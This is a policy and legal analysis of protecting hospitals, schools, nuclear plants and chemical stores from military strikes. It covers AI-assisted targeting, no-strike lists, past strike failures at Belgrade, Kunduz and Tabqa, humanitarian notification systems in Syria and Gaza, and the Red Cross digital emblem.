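Article 52 also requires an attacker who doubts whether a place normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a school or a house, is in military use to presume that it is not. The United States accepts a similar rule. According to Kumar, the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* has since 2023 described a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

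The presumption has two weaknesses at sensitive sites. It concerns how people use a place, not what it contains, so no rule requires a planner to presume that an unlabelled tank is full of chlorine. It also applies only when someone is in doubt, and an outdated record that plainly lists a building as military may leave its readers certain that the building is military.

### When a machine proposes the target

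Suppose that software flags a warehouse as a drone workshop with 90% confidence. That number may measure only how closely the building and its traffic resemble those of known workshops. The officer must still find out whether a clinic has moved into the other half of the building, or whether there are solvent tanks behind it. The warehouse will still be there tomorrow, so it is feasible to get a fresh image and a second source. Far less checking would be feasible if a missile launcher were about to fire from the car park.

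Völkerrechtsblog argues that the duty covers the software as well as the target, so commanders must assess whether the system is reliable, and having a person present at the final decision is not enough. No treaty expressly requires this, but the argument is sound. An officer who relied on an informant without asking about past accuracy would hardly be doing everything feasible. However, an officer at a screen cannot test a system like Maven, so most of this duty must fall on those who buy it, test it and decide how units may use it.

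Marta Bo, a researcher interviewed for Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), says AI targeting platforms can flag old data and prompt more checks, so running one on outdated data without those features turned on would itself breach the duty to take precautions. This argument depends on what the particular platform can do, and it is unconfirmed whether AI had any part in selecting the Minab school.

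Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* acknowledges that whether a check is feasible depends on the time available. But if an attacker could skip checks because it had chosen to strike 1,000 targets in a day, it would have hardly any duty left. Lack of time is weakest as an excuse when the site is fixed, because such sites rarely have to be hit within the hour. AI may make the duty stricter, because a check that once took an analyst a day becomes feasible when software can do it in a minute.

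### Can an honest mistake be unlawful?

Lawyers disagree mainly about whether the ban on attacking civilian objects depends on what a building really is or on what the attacker reasonably believed it to be. The dispute has intensified since the strike on the school in Minab. According to the preliminary US assessment, outdated records still listed the school as part of a naval base.

Just Security argues that the target must actually be a military objective. A "sincere but negligent belief" that it was one does not make the strike lawful, though it may reduce the guilt of the people involved. Failing to verify the target is a separate violation.

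The opposing view rests on the fact that commanders can act only on what they know. Kumar writes that the Pentagon's manual requires them to tell lawful from unlawful targets "in good faith based on the information available to them at the time", and that under it, poor military judgement, including mistakes that kill civilians, does not by itself breach the duty to take precautions. Kumar also describes Brian Cox, a retired US military lawyer, as generally sceptical that mistaken strikes are unlawful. This view has some merit, because if every strike based on a false belief were unlawful, a careful commander's compliance would depend partly on luck. But a state can owe compensation for a wrong even if nobody committed a crime, and the family of someone killed suffers the same loss either way.

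Just Security notes that even the American approach requires the attacker's belief to be reasonable, so a careless mistake can be unlawful under both views, and they disagree mainly about mistakes made despite reasonable care. Boothby argues that planners should be judged by the information they had, but still thinks the Minab attack appears to have broken the bans on attacking civilians and civilian objects. Boothby also faults Iran for having a school so close to a military compound. That would not excuse the attacker, because one side's violations do not release the other from its duties. In April 2026, more than 100 international law experts based in the United States said the strike was likely unlawful.

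An unlawful strike is a war crime only if the person responsible had a guilty state of mind. Kumar argues that recklessness can be enough, citing rulings of the Yugoslavia tribunal. Just Security replies that the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge, and that even gross negligence is not enough. The US military also takes "wilful" to mean deliberate. It found no war crime in its 2015 strikes on the Kunduz hospital, although its investigators concluded that some personnel had failed to follow the rules.

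Bo thinks the failures at Minab were so plain that it would be hard to deny that the planners at least consciously accepted the risk of hitting civilians. That seems too strong on the public evidence. Someone who trusts a false record does not knowingly take that risk unless they also know that nobody is reviewing the records. According to Just Security, a charge of dereliction of duty under US military law is more realistic. It requires that a service member neglected a duty they knew or should have known about, not that they intended to hit a school.

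These analyses apply directly when an attacker mistakes a hospital for a barracks, but less well when a planner correctly identifies an ammunition depot and overlooks the ammonia tank next to it. The depot is a lawful target, so the strike does not break the ban on attacking civilian objects. It must still meet the rules on proportionality and precautions, which depend on what the planner expected or could feasibly have found out. An honest mistake about what a site contains is therefore harder to call unlawful than one about what the site is, even if it kills more people.

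### Rules proposed for autonomous weapons

Since 2024 a group of government experts has been drafting possible rules under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's December draft, would ban autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. It would also have states restrict the types of targets, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and confine the weapons to a defined perimeter and to "military objects".

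The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants tighter limits. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It would allow those that target objects only against "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships, because the status of other objects can change. A civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be an ordinary bus again by the time the weapon strikes. The ICRC says earlier drafts contained this restriction and objects to its removal, although the December wording, "military objects", is looser than the ICRC's.

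The ICRC's limit would give sensitive sites considerable protection without naming them. A chemical plant or power station can become a military objective through its use, but it is not one by nature, so no autonomous weapon could lawfully select it. A weapon could still select a tank parked beside an ammonia store, and the store's protection would then have to come from the limits on area and effects.

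On 4 September 2026 the experts adopted their final report by consensus. The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one capable of "identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by a human operator, as quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Decision-support systems would normally fall outside that description, but Aurel Sari, who wrote the post, thinks the wording could include sensors and analysis software that feed an autonomous weapon. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the report did not fully reflect the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

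At UN talks on AI weapons in Geneva on 21 November, governments agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit themselves to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports. The convention works by consensus, so any one of those three can block a stronger text.

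Neither the December draft nor the ICRC's proposals name nuclear plants, chemical stores or hospitals, and the November decision sets a timetable rather than limits on targets. Existing law would still apply to autonomous weapons, including the hospital rules and, for states that have joined the Protocol, Article 56. The larger gap concerns decision-support systems, because a treaty on autonomous weapons would rarely apply when one of these systems gives a human planner an outdated record. The duty to verify would then be the main protection.

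## How do no-strike lists work, and when have they failed?

A planner with hundreds of targets cannot investigate every neighbouring building from scratch, so armed forces keep exclusion lists. The United States uses two kinds. A no-strike list names places that law or policy protects from attack, and a restricted target list names lawful targets that units may strike only within stated limits or with higher approval.

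The most detailed public account of both is a 2015 instruction from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (CJCSI 3160.01B). The Joint Chiefs did not approve it for public release, but it came out through a freedom-of-information request. They have since replaced it, so current practice may differ in detail.

### Building the list

Each regional US command keeps a no-strike list for its own part of the world, and the commander should appoint one person to coordinate it. The coordinator starts by searching the Modernized Integrated Database, where every facility has a five-digit code for its function, such as 43410 for a hospital or 42140 for a nuclear power plant. To make the first draft for a country, the coordinator pulls out every site there that has one of a core set of codes.

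Other organisations then nominate sites that the search missed. The Defense Intelligence Agency keeps records of embassies, schools, religious buildings and waterworks, and its medical intelligence centre does the same for hospitals. Allies and civilian departments such as the State Department should report where their own people work. Commands can also expect nominations from aid groups, and any nomination may come by fax, phone, email or in person. An analyst has to verify each one, and the Defense Intelligence Agency checks for common database faults, such as one building with two identification numbers. If an unverified site is in danger, the command may list it first and verify it afterwards. That order seems right, since patients can die if a site is missing from the list, whereas a mistaken entry usually just delays the attacker.

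The list sorts facilities into two categories. Category I, the more sensitive, includes hospitals, schools, embassies, places of worship, refugee camps and dams. Category II includes housing, markets, food stores and most of the electricity supply. Neither category gives absolute protection, because a command can leave a site off the list if it also serves a military purpose.

The written description of Category I also includes industrial plants and storage depots that could release toxic chemicals, but the matching codes cover nuclear power plants, water treatment and sewage works, not chemical plants or ammonia stores. A search by code would therefore find a town's hospital and miss its ammonia tank, unless somebody had nominated the tank by hand. The tables also have no code for enrichment plants or research reactors. Electrical substations, which a reactor may need for cooling, are in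 Category II and outside the core set. Later editions may have closed these gaps.

Analysts rarely have time to examine a whole country. The Joint Chiefs tell them to concentrate on the existing target lists and, without other guidance, to work down from the capital to towns of fewer than 20,000 people. This puts the most populated places first, but large chemical stores are often outside cities because they are dangerous.

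### What an entry records

A no-strike list entry must give at least the country, an identification number, the status of the record, the function code, the name, the coordinates and the method used to obtain them. The method matters because some satellite images are too coarse for the software that later measures distances. Military commands should also ask for an outline of the site. A large hospital can cover several hectares, so if the entry gives only its central point, a ward 150 metres away may look like a separate building.

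The Joint Chiefs ask people who nominate a site for a no-strike list to include how many staff it has and when they work, if known, but do not ask what dangerous material it holds or how much. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency can model the toxic cloud that a planned strike might release, but a planner would first need a reason to request this.

A school or clinic inside a military base needs its own no-strike entry and outline, a rule clearly relevant to the school at Minab. Analysts must assume that the facility serves its protected function unless someone confirms otherwise. The base and the facility may share an identification number and differ only in function code and suffix.

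### Comparing targets and removing sites

Whenever a command changes its no-strike list or one of its target lists, it must compare the no-strike list with the target lists and resolve any conflict. Planners can display the no-strike list as a layer on the map. Before an attack, they must check the target against the latest version of the list, even if the target appeared only minutes earlier.

A program can make this comparison without AI by measuring the distance between the aim point and each listed outline, and it can check 1,000 targets almost as quickly as one. No-strike checks can therefore keep up with a system like Maven more easily than human review can. The weakness is in the data, because the program returns "no conflict" for a hospital missing from the list, just as it does for an empty field.

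The Joint Chiefs want frequent reviews of the no-strike list but set no interval. They also let reviewers check only additions and deletions, on the grounds that the older entries have already been verified. A clinic that moved last year could therefore stay on the list at its old address indefinitely.

Normally only the regional commander, or someone the commander designates, can take a site off the list. Staff must log the time and the reason, then add a second record with a "hostile" function code and keep the protected record in the database. They should work to delete the protected record if the site shows no sign of returning to its old use within 12 months. Intelligence analysts are supposed to keep watching the site after that. If they do not, a hospital that reopens after the deletion will have no protection on the list.

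A unit may strike a listed site without first removing it from the no-strike list if intelligence confirms military use and the strike is urgent, or if troops are taking fire from the site. Some exception is unavoidable, since a patrol under fire from a clinic roof cannot wait for headquarters to update the list. But this means the people with the strongest reason to shoot may decide whether the exception applies.

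### Restricted targets

The restricted target list covers lawful targets where the wrong kind of strike could have unwanted effects. Each entry gives the target, the limits on how to strike it, who asked for those limits and why, and who can approve an attack. The reasons can include harm to civilians, damage to the environment, politics, or the loss of a useful source of intelligence.

Suppose an army fuel depot stands 200 metres from an ammonia tank. The depot is a lawful target and does not belong on a no-strike list. An entry on a restricted target list could allow only a small warhead, rule out aim points on the side facing the tank and reserve the decision for a general. This suits chemical hazards better than a simple ban, because the entry describes the danger. However, the restriction applies only to the depot, so a planner who later picks a radio mast on the other side of the tank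 would find no warning about the ammonia on the restricted list.

### The India–Pakistan exchange

American no-strike lists depend on what American analysts know about other countries. India and Pakistan instead identify their own nuclear sites to each other. Under the agreement reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (1988), each state gives the other the latitude and longitude of its nuclear installations every 1 January and whenever something changes. Each also promises not to damage the other's installations or encourage anyone else to do so.

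Unlike Article 56 of Additional Protocol I, the agreement also protects nuclear sites that do not generate electricity, including research reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants, fuel factories, and any place that stores significant quantities of radioactive material. It also has no exception for a plant that supplies power to the military.

The agreement entered into force on 27 January 1991, and the two states have exchanged lists since 1992, according to Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). The exchange on 1 January 2026 was the 35th in a row, according to News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026), so the exchanges continued after the Kargil war of 1999 and the four-day conflict of May 2025. During the 2025 conflict, rumours spread that India had hit a nuclear storage site in Pakistan's Kirana Hills. India denied this,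 and the IAEA said no Pakistani nuclear facility had released radiation.

It is hard to know how much credit the list deserves, because India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons, which gives each a strong reason to leave the other's nuclear sites alone. Each has also questioned whether the other's list is complete. *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement*, by the American nuclear security non-profit NTI, describes the definition of a facility as unclear and finds no compliance measures. India has proposed extending the ban to civilian and economic targets, but Pakistan has refused. Mehmood (2024), in *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack*, sees the fighting around Ukraine's nuclear plants and the debate about bombing Iran's nuclear programme as signs that states are again tempted to treat nuclear sites as ordinary targets.

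The exchange has one clear advantage in preventing errors, because the locations come from the owner, who always knows where its reactor is. But the agreement does not require either air force to load the coordinates into its targeting system, and a list that stays in the foreign ministry cannot correct a mistake on a pilot's map.

### Belgrade, 1999: an old address

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five 2,000-pound satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The strike killed three Chinese journalists and injured 20 embassy staff, according to the *State Dept. Report on Accidental Bombing of Chinese Embassy*, which an American envoy presented to the Chinese government.

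The bombs landed where planners had aimed them. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military procurement agency, about 300 metres away. The CIA had its street address, 2 Bulevar Umetnosti, but none of the three maps it consulted showed the building. An intelligence officer estimated the location of number 2 by drawing lines across the map from known addresses on parallel streets. The estimate was wrong because the parallel streets did not follow the same numbering.

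The no-strike check should have exposed the mistake. Tenet (1999), then director of the CIA, told Congress in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* that staff had searched several databases for any embassy, hospital or school near the chosen location. Every database that included the Chinese embassy still had it about four miles away, at the address it had left in 1996. American officials had visited the new building, and the correct address was in a 1997 intelligence report and the phone book, but nobody had entered it in the databases.

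Checking several databases gave little extra protection because the databases were not independent. The target database and the "no-hit list" held the same outdated address, a common-cause failure in which one fault defeats several safeguards at once. Another check was circular because the European Command compared the target's coordinates with a database entry that an analyst had made for the same target.

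One intelligence officer, who came across the proposal by chance, remembered that the procurement agency was a block away, although even this officer did not suspect that the proposed target was an embassy. The officer telephoned the task force in Naples on 4 May and found supporting evidence that evening, but left for a training course before passing it on. On 7 May the officer returned, learned that the strike was due that night and called again, but the bomber was already on its way.

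Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, told the same hearing that the no-strike system was sound in concept but inadequate in practice, because nobody kept its databases up to date (*Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*, 1999). He said the embassy strike was the only case, among about 900 targets, in which planners had located the target in the wrong building. China rejected the American explanation. The Observer reported later in 1999 that NATO had hit the embassy deliberately, which the American and British governments denied.

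If the official account is right, the case is an argument for no-strike lists as well as a warning about them, because one correct entry would have caught a completely different kind of error. Hamre also pointed out that an oil refinery is easy to recognise from above, unlike an office block. For the same reason, a nuclear power plant is probably safer from this mistake than a clinic in a rented building or a warehouse full of chemicals.

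### Kunduz, 2015: a list the crew could not see

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship supporting US special forces and Afghan troops fired on a trauma hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for about half an hour. Military investigators found that at least 30 people died. Doctors Without Borders (MSF, 2016), which ran the hospital, put the toll at 42, including 14 of its staff.

This time the military had properly entered the hospital in the no-strike database with the right coordinates, which MSF had given to several US officials, according to the *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, published by CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East and Afghanistan. But the crew had no ready access to the database. The gunship took off an hour early with little more than a radio frequency, a call sign and approximate coordinates, according to a Department of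 Defense briefing on the lessons of the strike. The rest of the information was supposed to arrive electronically during the flight, but the satellite link failed. After someone fired a missile at the aircraft, it moved several miles away from the city centre. The crew then mistook the hospital for a Taliban-held building about 400 metres from it that fitted the same general description.

People on the ground could still have used the list. General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, told reporters in November 2015 that the crew had sent the hospital's coordinates to its headquarters one minute before firing. Headquarters had access to the no-strike list, but nobody noticed the match. This failure is perhaps the best argument for having software check every aim point, because an automatic comparison would have taken less than a second.

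The crew opened fire at about 2:08 a.m., and MSF staff began alerting US officials at about 2:19. But their messages had to pass through several headquarters, and at first nobody was sure who was attacking. The attack stopped at about 2:38.

CENTCOM (2016) announced that the military had afterwards begun loading the no-strike database onto aircraft before take-off and had verified the coordinates of similar facilities. Commanders punished those involved with administrative measures, including reprimands and removal from command. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) also recommended a written targeting procedure explaining how to use the no-strike list, which suggests that units had lacked clear instructions. A preloaded list still works when the radio fails, but it starts to go out of date at take-off. This is a small problem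 on a gunship's night flight and a larger one for a weapon programmed days before launch.

### Tabqa, 2017: listed and struck anyway

The Tabqa dam holds back a long reservoir on the Euphrates in northern Syria. On 26 March 2017, explosions hit the dam while Islamic State fighters held it and American-backed Syrian forces were trying to take it. The American commander in the campaign said at the time that the dam was not a coalition target, but Islamic State, Syria and Russia blamed the United States.

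Nearly five years later, The New York Times reported that a secret American special operations unit, Task Force 9, had bombed the dam, which was on the no-strike list, with some of the largest conventional bombs in the US arsenal. According to the newspaper, military engineers had advised against a strike, and a report had warned that flooding from a breach might kill tens of thousands of people. Former officials said the unit avoided the usual approval by using a procedure meant for emergencies. One bunker-busting bomb went through five floors of the dam's control tower and failed to explode.

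The dam held, but the attack started a fire and disabled equipment that controlled the flow of water. The reservoir rose by about 50 feet and nearly spilled over the dam. The warring parties agreed to an emergency ceasefire so that engineers could make repairs, and an air strike later killed three of the people who had gone in to help. US Central Command acknowledged dropping three 2,000-pound bombs. It denied targeting the dam itself or evading procedures, and said the bombs had hit only towers attached to the dam and that commanders had approved limited strikes on the towers in advance.

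The evidence is weaker than for Belgrade and Kunduz because it comes from a newspaper's sources rather than a published inquiry. On either account, though, the people who ordered the strike knew what the structure was. They relied on their own judgement that it would survive, which a better database would not have changed. Good weapon planning may have helped the dam survive, but it was also lucky that one of the bombs failed to explode.

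### What a list cannot do

A no-strike list cannot protect a site its makers don't know about. After the US bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, CIA director George Tenet told Congress that it was impossible to keep databases of cities worldwide current. War adds to the difficulty because doctors open field hospitals in basements, and firms move chemicals away from the front to whatever warehouse is free. US agencies promised after the bombing to report embassy moves and to ask other governments where their buildings were. Embassies are an easy case because governments want their locations known. But the owner of an ammonia store may have no way to contact an enemy air force, and may prefer secrecy if the ammonia also goes into explosives.

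Changes of use are just as hard to track. An entry lists one function for a site until someone edits it, but a school can become a barracks in an afternoon and a school again a month later. If analysts update the entry late, troops may hold fire while fighters shoot at them from the building, or bomb it after children have returned to class. The danger from a chemical store depends on how full its tanks are, so analysts would also have to track deliveries.

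A no-strike list also cannot bind someone with the authority to override it. The commander who approves the list can remove sites from it, and the exceptions for urgent strikes and self-defence give units in the field part of that power. Software could block a weapon's release until a second officer had confirmed the override. That would slow a crew that had misread the map, as at Kunduz, but at Tabqa it would have helped only if the second officer had disagreed with the first.

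## Can a site make itself known to an attacker?

A no-strike list protects only the places its makers know about, so hospitals, aid groups and governments also tell attackers directly where protected sites are. They put signs on buildings and send coordinates to the warring parties through notification systems. The Red Cross is also developing a digital emblem that a computer can check. All of these measures depend on the attacker wanting to avoid the site.

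### Signs on buildings

The red cross on a white background dates from 1864. The red crescent and the red crystal, which states added later, carry the same legal meaning. Dams, dykes and nuclear power stations have their own sign under Additional Protocol I, three bright orange circles in a row. Displaying it is optional, and a site without it keeps its legal protection. Chemical plants have no such sign. Ammonia tanks often carry hazard labels, but those are meant for fire crews nearby and are too small to read from an aircraft.

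A painted emblem works best when someone views the building in daylight through an ordinary camera. Thermal cameras record heat, so a red cross at the same temperature as the white paint around it may barely show. Radar does not show colour, and a missile flying to stored coordinates may not image the building at all. The technical rules attached to the Protocol recommend a black undercoat for the red paint, which makes the emblem easier to see in infrared. There is little public evidence on how well this works with current military sensors.

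By the 1970s, the ICRC had concluded that a visual emblem alone was no longer enough (D'Cunha and Vignati, 2026, *IHL's lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem*). States then agreed on light and radio signals, such as a flashing blue light for medical aircraft, but mainly ships and aircraft use them. Vehicles and buildings still depend largely on painted markings. On the night of 1 April 2024, an Israeli drone struck three cars belonging to the aid group World Central Kitchen in Gaza, killing seven people. The group's logo was on the car roofs, but Israeli officers said it was not visible to the drone's camera in the dark.

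Another problem is that image-recognition software recognises only what its training has covered. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored*, an opinion piece, argues that protective emblems and aid groups' logos "appear to be absent" from military training data, or that the models treat them as background. The piece names no dataset, and armed forces keep theirs secret, so this claim is plausible but unproven. Its firmer point is that the Pentagon has no specific requirement for targeting algorithms to recognise aid workers, and no standard for measuring whether they do. It proposes pass/fail tests in which the software must not recommend a strike when an emblem is present.

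A model that recognised every official emblem would still miss many clinics. According to *Digital Emblems*, a draft on technical standards by Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues (2026), most medical aid groups use their own logos, even where they could use the red cross. A weapon that holds fire when it detects an emblem would therefore also need to recognise dozens of logos.

### How coordinates reach the military

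In a notification system, hospitals or aid groups give their coordinates to warring parties to avoid being attacked. The UN's humanitarian coordination office, OCHA, runs most of these systems. Joining is voluntary for both sides. Chatham House, a British think tank, stresses that those who send a notification are informing the military, not asking for its approval. A clinic that never sends one is still legally protected.

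The UN tightened its deconfliction procedure in Syria in September 2019, according to extracts from a UN inquiry in Hamza's *Syria, Deconfliction of Humanitarian Facilities*. An aid group emails its coordinates on a standard form. OCHA plots them on a map and sends it back, and the group confirms the location. OCHA then gives the notification a reference number, sends it to the US-led coalition, Turkey and Russia, and asks each to acknowledge it. Before the change, OCHA forwarded whatever it received without checking it, so a clinic's typing mistake would have gone straight to the military.

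These steps end when an officer acknowledges an email. The armed forces must still verify the site, add it to the no-strike list and make sure the people approving strikes see it. The UN does not control this part. In Yemen, field commanders in the Saudi-led coalition "routinely failed to consult" the notified locations before approving attacks, according to independent experts cited in Just Security's *Humanitarian Notification in Gaza is Broken* (2024). The Kunduz hospital had the same problem in 2015, when its coordinates were in the database but the crew did not have them.

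Software could check coordinates that a military has been notified of as easily as it checks a no-strike list, but there is little public information on whether any military feeds these notifications automatically into its AI targeting software.

### Notified sites in Syria

In 2019 the UN secretary-general set up a board of inquiry into seven attacks in north-west Syria on places that were on the notification list or had UN support. The board thought it "highly probable" that government forces had carried out four of the attacks, and three of those four places were on the list, according to BBC News' *Syria War*.

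Wrong coordinates don't explain the attacks for which details are public. In September 2018, OCHA sent Russia the correct location of a child protection centre in Ariha. An air strike landed about 50 metres from the centre on 27 July 2019, and another the next day landed two or three metres away and brought down its front wall. OCHA had also sent Russia the correct location of a health centre in Rakaya Sijneh about four months before an explosion 15 metres away put it out of service.

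It is less clear who received the information. OCHA did not notify the Syrian government because it expected Russia to pass the details on, and the board could not establish whether Russia did. Syrian pilots may never have had the coordinates, or they may have ignored them or even used them to aim.

OCHA had notified the coalition and Turkey of the Nayrab refugee camp's location, but not the armed groups on the other side of the front line. Projectiles hit the camp in May 2019 and killed 11 people. The board thought those armed groups had probably fired them. It recommended that OCHA notify every warring party directly, including the Syrian government and relevant armed groups, and always ask for an acknowledgement.

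The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect objected that the inquiry, by dwelling on the faults of the notification system, moved the blame from the attackers to OCHA. The Syria Justice and Accountability Centre, in *UN Fails to Acknowledge Own Failures in Hospital Attacks Inquiry*, complained that the UN had been too lenient with itself. Both complaints can be fair, because better procedures would have helped against a careless air force but not against one that was deliberately seeking out hospitals.

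Just Security reports that journalists found Russian or Syrian forces had struck 27 of 182 notified sites within eight months, and 69 notified sites between 2015 and 2020. The first figure is about 15%, even though both forces were supposed to avoid these sites. It does not show whether notification raised or lowered the risk of attack, because nobody has a comparable rate for similar sites that were not on the list. Attacks on health care were common throughout the war. Physicians for Human Rights confirmed 595 attacks on at least 350 health facilities between March 2011 and February 2020.

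### Notified sites in Gaza

Aid groups in Gaza submitted the coordinates of their offices, clinics, warehouses and guesthouses to a UN unit. Stars and Stripes (2024) spoke to American and UN officials, former Israeli commanders and aid workers about the wider coordination system, and called it opaque and said it had never really worked.

Counts of the failures differ widely. Human Rights Watch documented eight Israeli strikes on aid convoys or premises after Israel had been told their locations, and these killed or injured at least 31 aid workers, according to The National (2024). Middle East Eye's *Over 350 humanitarian sites and aid convoys hit in Gaza* counts at least 357 notified sites and convoys hit between 7 October 2023 and the World Central Kitchen strike. Human Rights Watch was investigating individual cases, while the larger figure may include buildings damaged by strikes on neighbouring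 targets. Neither count comes with the total number of notified sites, so a failure rate cannot be calculated.

Individual cases show more about where the system broke down. On 1 February 2024, Israeli tank fire hit an apartment building that housed Doctors Without Borders staff and their families, killing two people and injuring seven. The Israeli military had confirmed the building's coordinates beforehand, so somebody had read the notification. World Central Kitchen had also agreed its convoy's route with the military. Israel's own investigation found that the strike on the convoy broke military protocol, and the military then set up a new coordination cell. Later that month, a senior UN official told Middle East Eye that "nothing substantive" had changed.

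These cases show that correct coordinates are not enough to protect a site, whether a person or an AI system proposes the target, though they do not establish whether AI had any part in choosing these targets. The failures also limited medical care. A senior employee of an aid group whose guesthouse was attacked told Human Rights Watch that the group could not risk sending more staff into Gaza, and that this was a key reason it could not provide more medical services.

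No central body records attacks on notified sites, so militaries and aid groups rely on scattered reports. Just Security proposes a reporting portal, preferably under OCHA, that would record when a group notified its location, how the military replied and what happened afterwards. That would help distinguish notices that never arrived from those that arrived but changed nothing. The portal would still leave out chemical stores, because notification systems exist for humanitarian work.

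### The digital emblem

The digital emblem would mark computer systems, such as a hospital's patient records or an aid group's servers. A hacker on another continent can't see the red cross on a hospital roof. The ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems* describes the digital emblem's purpose as signalling legal protection in cyberspace. After nearly four years of consultations, the ICRC settled on a design called the Authentic Digital Emblem, or ADEM.

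The emblem is a short digital record that a hospital signs with a secret cryptographic key and publishes under its internet domain name. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the hospital signed the record and that nobody has altered it since. A state or another competent authority also has to vouch for the hospital, because otherwise an arms manufacturer could sign an emblem for itself. An attacker who has picked out a server looks up its domain name, fetches any emblem attached to it and checks the signatures.

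An attacker must be able to check the emblem without the hospital noticing. Fainchtein and colleagues explain that a detectable check would alert the hospital to a possible attack, so attackers would stop checking. One open problem is that a signature proves which domain published an emblem, but not that it is the right domain. Rosenberg's *Digital Emblems* (2026), a personal sketch of how the system might work, gives the example of a web address with a Cyrillic "а", which looks identical to the Latin letter on screen.

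The ICRC and the Swiss university ETH Zurich presented a prototype in Geneva on 9 July 2026, and several national Red Cross societies have tried it. Testing and refining it will take several more years, according to Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace*. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, began work in July 2025. A year later its working group had adopted one document, the draft list of requirements by Fainchtein and colleagues, according to IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem)*. The overall design and the protocol will follow. The UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, plans a technical report for January 2028 with support from the ICRC, Saudi Arabia, Microsoft and Broadcom, according to its *Digital International Humanitarian Law Emblems* (2025).

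Political support for a digital emblem is broad but tentative. In October 2024 an international conference that brings together all 196 parties to the Geneva Conventions adopted a resolution encouraging the ICRC to continue its work on the emblem. The resolution does not commit any state to respect a digital emblem. For that, states would have to amend the technical annex of Additional Protocol I or negotiate a new protocol. The Internet Governance Forum (2025) therefore overstates the resolution when it describes it as international legal consensus. More than 160 technology companies have also pledged support, but in their pledge, published by the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, they still ask states to "further assess and clarify" what the emblem is for and whether it is feasible.

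### Could it stop a missile?

As currently planned, the digital emblem would not inform physical targeting, though the IETF's drafts have moved slightly in that direction. In January 2026, the draft requirements in *Digital Emblems* (Deccio, Fainchtein and colleagues, 2026) defined what an emblem marks as a digital resource, system or service. The July version also allows "a place or thing". But its section on the law of war still describes marking digital services, and the group's charter, reproduced in the IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem) Internet Drafts*, requires each emblem to identify what it marks by a domain name, which a drone crew cannot see by looking at a roof.

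A later version could include coordinates. A targeting cell might then download all the signed emblems for a region and compare them with its aim points, much as it would use notifications, but with proof of who issued each emblem. Downloading the whole set would also avoid revealing which building the cell was interested in. Nobody has settled even the basic details. Rosenberg, for example, asks whether the boundary of a protected place should be a flat outline or a three-dimensional shape.

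The drafts list the orange-circle sign among the emblems that could be made digital, which would cover nuclear power stations and dams. They also suggest that emblems could be defined for civilian infrastructure, such as a substation that supplies a hospital. They mention labels for certain shipments that the chemical weapons treaty controls, but propose no protective emblem for a chlorine or ammonia store.

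### Does marking a site help the enemy?

An enemy that is told where a hospital is can use the location to attack it. Many people believe that Russia and Syria deliberately struck sites whose locations they had been given. The designers of the digital emblem accept that displaying one can increase the risk of attack, and they want hospitals to be able to remove it without leaving a trace, which is impossible with coordinates already emailed to an enemy.

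Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's unit on arms and the conduct of hostilities, addressed the worry that marking a site could attract attacks in an interview with Swissinfo. He said that when states adopted the red cross in 1864, some might have feared that marked ambulances would draw more fire, but the opposite happened. This precedent is weak evidence for a war with drones and satellite-guided bombs, and Gisel added that "time will tell".

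Many of these locations are not secret. Any modern air force can find a large hospital or a nuclear power station on a map, so marking one tells an attacker almost nothing new. Disclosing the location of a surgical unit hidden in a basement is much riskier. OCHA's system in Syria allowed for this risk by letting aid groups choose which warring parties OCHA would notify.

Chemical stores are the hardest case because their contents are secret even when their location is known. Revealing that a plain warehouse holds chlorine could prevent a disaster if the enemy is careful, but cause one if the enemy is ruthless. The owner has to guess which kind of enemy it faces. A confidential exchange between governments, like the one India and Pakistan have for nuclear sites, seems safer than a sign on the roof.

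Disclosure can also help after an attack. If a military has acknowledged a notification, it cannot easily claim that it did not know the building was a clinic. The digital emblem would be weaker evidence. The attacker's check is meant to be undetectable, so a hospital could prove that its emblem was available but not that the attacker had looked at it.

### False marking

An army could paint a red cross on an ammunition store, or report a command post as a clinic. Both would break the law of war, and if they became common, attackers would stop trusting real emblems. But accusations of misuse can be unfounded. In July 2019 Syria told the UN that armed groups had taken over every health facility in Idlib province. The UN board of inquiry found nothing to support this at the Rakaya health centre, where staff were still treating patients when it was attacked.

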